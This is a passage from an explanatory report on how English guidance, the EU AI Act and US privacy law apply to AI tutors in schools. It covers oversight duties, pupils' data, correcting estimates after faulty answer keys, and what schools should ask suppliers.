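A tutor that does well in such a trial must still meet legal requirements, and so must the school that uses it. England relies mostly on guidance. The European Union has a binding AI law whose main duties for tutors begin in December 2027, and the United States has privacy laws but no national standard for AI tutors. None of these rules limits the share of generated questions that may be wrong, so a school has to set that limit in its contract with the supplier.

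### England's product safety standards

England's rules are in the Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards from January 2025. An update on 19 January 2026 added standards on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. The standards are mainly for developers and suppliers, though schools can use them to judge products. If a tutor runs on another company's LLM, the supplier that deals with the school has to make sure the LLM also meets the standards.

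Suppliers should test a product with a realistic range of users, including children if it is meant for them, and test each new version before release. The product should log what pupils type and what it replies, alert staff to harmful content or a possible safeguarding problem, and show teachers how long each pupil uses it. The department also expects a privacy notice that children can understand, an assessment of the risks to their data, and no training of models on personal data without a lawful basis. Pupils own the copyright in their original work, which may include a written explanation but is unlikely to include an answer like 11/12. A supplier needs a parent's permission to train a model on that work if the pupil is under 18.

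The standards on cognitive development affect a practice tutor most. By default, a product should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. It should start with a hint or a partial step, and show the full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. If Nadia answers 3/7, the tutor can ask whether the whole ride can be shorter than its first part, but it shouldn't immediately show her 8/12 + 3/12. The tutor should also tell teachers when pupils seem to be relying on it to think for them, for example by pasting in text or clicking to reveal a solution. The Turkish trial of GPT Base and GPT Tutor supports starting with hints. Some teachers may find the rule too strict, because a complete worked example is a common way to introduce a new method.

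The manipulation standards rule out flattery, guilt, peer pressure, unjustified confidence, and designs that prolong use for engagement or revenue. They allow completion badges but not prizes with real-world value. Under a related standard, products should have time limits, including one that pupils cannot bypass. This is a sensible precaution because an AI tutor can keep generating questions indefinitely.

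The standards are guidance. Most use "should" or "we expect", and the document sets no penalties of its own. A ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Schools* describes them more strongly, as safeguards that developers "must meet". A school can make them binding by writing them into its contract, and some of the laws they refer to, such as data protection and equality law, apply anyway. How the standards apply to real products is also unsettled, and the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites examples for a resource that will show this.

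No standard deals directly with the accuracy of generated questions. A product should "consistently perform as intended", and its supplier should support any claims with evidence, but a tutor with 2.2% of its questions wrong, the rate in the Campus AI audit, could arguably meet both requirements. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the department had assessed how incorrect information in AI tutoring affects children's attainment. The minister's written reply (Bailey, 2026, in *Education*) pointed to the standards, benchmarks and trials but mentioned no such assessment.

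### The government's tutoring programme

In January 2026 the government announced AI tutoring tools that would be available to schools by the end of 2027. Its press release, *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*, states that 450,000 children on free school meals could use them each year. This number is only a rough estimate. The press release applies it to Years 9 to 11, while the programme's page, *AI Classroom Tutors*, applies it to Years 9 and 10. The release also cites evidence that one-to-one tutoring speeds up learning by about five months, but this doesn't show that an AI tool would do the same.

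In April the government offered up to eight organisations £300,000 each to develop tools for English, mathematics, science and languages. *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* states that participants must meet the product safety standards and that pupils' work will not be used to train AI models without parental permission. The contracts pay for research and design. Schools would get the finished tutors through a separate purchase, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*.

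The programme is still at an early stage, and its web page lists the work as being in the "discovery" phase. The government chose eight suppliers in June, but PA Consulting replaced Google within weeks (Kenney, 2026, *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools*). The other suppliers include Pearson and Eedi, the company behind the LearnLM trial. In September the new prime minister dissolved the department that was running the programme with the Department for Education. Supervised testing was due to start in the summer, but neither the programme page nor Kenney's article gives any results from pupils. It was also unclear whether the tools would be chatbots and how closely teachers would have to supervise them. Professional tutors had already raised the question of supervision in June (Kenney, 2026, *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*).

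The government is also developing national benchmarks to check that AI models are accurate, age-appropriate and safe. These could partly make up for the lack of an accuracy standard, but according to the programme page, they are not currently meant to help schools decide which tools are suitable. A good score for a model also would not prove that the answer keys in a particular question bank are correct.

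### Which tutors EU law treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties, short of a ban, on systems that it classes as high-risk. Point 3(b) of Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, covers AI systems meant for judging what people in educational institutions have learned, including systems that use the results to "steer the learning process". A tutor that estimates a student's mastery from their answers and then picks their next question does both. Limante (2026), a legal officer at the EU's AI Office, explains in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Its Implications for AI in Education* that the educational institutions covered include schools, universities and adult education.

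The table applies this wording to some typical products. Whether the wording covers a product depends on the supplier's stated purpose, so it can cover one program but not a similar one.

| Product | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Tutor that estimates mastery and chooses each pupil's next question | High-risk |
| The same tutor, with a teacher approving each choice | High-risk |
| One company's question generator linked to another's learner model | High-risk if the combined system evaluates pupils |
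| Program that writes a question bank for teachers and never receives pupils' answers | Outside point 3(b) |
| Revision app sold only to families for use at home | Probably outside, because it is not for use in an institution |
| Tutor whose estimates decide which level of course a pupil may take | High-risk, possibly also under point 3(c), on the level of education a person will receive |

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk. The supplier must show that the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without influencing a human decision, or does preparatory work. A program that sorts scanned answers by question number before a teacher marks them might qualify.

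An adaptive tutor probably won't qualify for the exemption, because systems that profile people never do. The Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their interests or behaviour. A learner model seems to fit this definition, since it uses a pupil's past answers to judge what the pupil knows and predict how they will do next.

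The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would also stop suppliers from avoiding the high-risk label simply by requiring a person to review the output, or by splitting a tutor into separate modules that together materially influence decisions about individuals. The Commission has until August 2027 to publish the final version.

### What human oversight would require

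The supplier of a high-risk tutor has to manage its risks, document how it works, keep logs, and confirm that it complies with the Act before selling it. The supplier must also state the tutor's accuracy in its instructions. This is more than the English standards require, but the Act sets no general minimum for accuracy. A school has to use the tutor as instructed and train the staff who oversee it. Public schools may also have to assess its effect on pupils' rights and register that they use it.

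Article 14, on human oversight, requires the supplier to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be aware of automation bias, which the marking experiments showed is a real problem.

For Tom's teacher, this would mean she could see why the tutor has kept him on same-denominator addition, change the tutor's estimate of him, withdraw a question and pause the program. A weekly report that she could read but not act on would probably fall short. Article 14 does not require her to approve every question in advance, because oversight has to be in proportion to the risk and to how independently the system works. The school must also choose someone with the training and authority to intervene, so a teaching assistant in this role would need permission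 to remove a question with a wrong answer key.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and the duties for education now start on 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. Technical standards and official guidance had been running late. If the Commission meets its August 2027 deadline, suppliers will have about four months between the final guidelines and the start of the duties.

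Some other parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025 it has banned inferring pupils' emotions from biometric data, with narrow exceptions, so an AI tutor can't use a webcam to judge whether a pupil is bored. Under the English standards, products should look for signs of distress in what pupils write, which doesn't require biometric data. Since August 2026, suppliers have also had to make sure pupils know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious.

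### The position in the United States

American federal law sets no accuracy test for AI tutors. In guidance issued in July 2025, the US Department of Education told schools that they could spend federal grants on AI tutoring and teaching materials if they followed the usual rules for those grants. The department also called for AI use to be led by educators, accessible, transparent and protective of pupils' data.

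The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act lets parents see their child's education records and ask the school to correct inaccurate ones. A school can often share records with a supplier without a parent's consent, but only if the supplier does work that school staff would otherwise do and the school controls how the supplier uses the records.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information online from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, has let schools consent on parents' behalf when the company uses the information only for the school's educational purposes. Amended rules, which companies had to follow by April 2026, bar them from keeping children's information indefinitely and require separate consent before they share it with another company to train AI.

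States add their own rules. California, for example, bans suppliers from selling pupils' data or using it for targeted advertising, and Ohio required public school districts to adopt an AI policy by July 2026.

### Answers, interests and disabilities

In Britain and the EU, a pupil's answers and the tutor's estimates are personal data if anyone can link them to the pupil. The school normally decides what the data are for, and the supplier may use them only on the school's instructions. A supplier that also wants to use the data to improve its own product needs a separate legal justification. The tutor can personalise questions while sending very little of this data to an LLM.

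| Information | Legal risk | What the LLM needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's answers | They reveal what he finds difficult | The skill and the mistake, without his name |
| Nadia's interests | Some interests suggest a religion or health condition | One topic, such as cycling |
| A pupil's disability | Health data have extra legal protection | An instruction such as "use sentences of no more than 12 words" |

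Replacing a pupil's name with a number reduces the harm if the LLM company leaks or misuses the request, but the record is not anonymous if the supplier can still match the number to the pupil. A menu of topics is also safer than a text box where pupils describe themselves, because an eleven-year-old may type far more personal information than the tutor needs.

Under the July amendments to the AI Act, suppliers and schools may now use sensitive data, such as whether a pupil is disabled, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, even if the system is not high-risk. A supplier could use such data to test whether the tutor underestimates disabled pupils. Using it would be harder to justify for the simpler test of sending the same request with different names, because that test works with invented pupils. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the new rule permits these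 checks but does not require them.

Privacy and safety can conflict. Under the English standards, products should log pupils' prompts, time and engagement, but store only the minimum needed. A school should agree with the supplier in advance who can see each type of record and how long the supplier keeps it before deleting it.

### Correcting a pupil's record

One reason to keep some records is to undo mistakes. Data protection law in Britain and the EU gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, and this probably covers an estimate of a pupil's ability based on a wrong answer key.

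In the earlier case, the tutor's estimate for Tom was 0.6 when an incorrect answer key of 5/16 made it mark his correct answer wrong. If he then gets two sound questions right before anyone notices the error, and the slip, guess and learning values stay the same, his estimate depends on how the supplier treats the faulty question.

| Treatment of the faulty question | Estimate after it | After one more right answer | After two more |
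|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it marked wrong | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Remove it from the record | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Re-mark it as right | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

If the supplier only fixes the answer key for future pupils, Tom stays below the 0.95 threshold and has to keep practising a skill he has probably mastered. If the question was sound and only the key was wrong, the tutor should re-mark his answer and update the later estimates. If the question left out a distance that pupils needed, answers to it are weak evidence of what they know, so it is fairer to remove the question.

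The correction will lower some pupils' estimates. A classmate who answered 5/16 may have moved on with an estimate that is far too high. The tutor could set that pupil a couple of new questions before sending them back to the skill. Both pupils also need to know what happened, because correcting their estimates doesn't correct the false feedback they received. The teacher should check whether the old estimates have already appeared in a report to parents or influenced a decision about sets.

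All this depends on the supplier keeping full records, including records of questions generated on the spot. Under the English standards, products should already log prompts and responses. The AI Act will require schools using high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months.

### What to ask a supplier

A school should ask for the fault rate in each subject, because an overall figure can hide a serious problem. If 80% of a tutor's questions are in mathematics, with a fault rate of 0.5%, and 20% are in history, with a rate of 8%, the overall rate is only 2%. The supplier should explain what it counted as a fault, how many questions people checked, and whether they checked them before or after automatic filtering. It should tell the school before it changes the model, and repeat the check when it does.

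The supplier should also state who reviewed what, whether reviewers saw the answer key first, and which questions reach pupils without human review.

The contract should set out how pupils and teachers report a faulty question, how soon the supplier withdraws it, and who tells the other schools that use it. The Taipei team's limit of 12 hours is a reasonable target for a shared bank. A teacher should be able to hide a question from her own class immediately. Before buying, the school can test the correction process by asking the supplier to plant a wrong answer key in a trial account, answer that question and two more, and then show the corrected estimate.

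Finally, schools should ask suppliers for evidence that the tutor improves learning, based on a comparison with similar pupils who did not use it and a later test taken without AI. Many suppliers will struggle to provide this. Lucas (2026), in *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'*, reports that a government-backed pilot in England found most companies' claims about their products "impossible to substantiate". A supplier without such evidence can still offer a short contract and help the school run a fair trial, and its price should reflect that nobody yet knows whether the tutor works.
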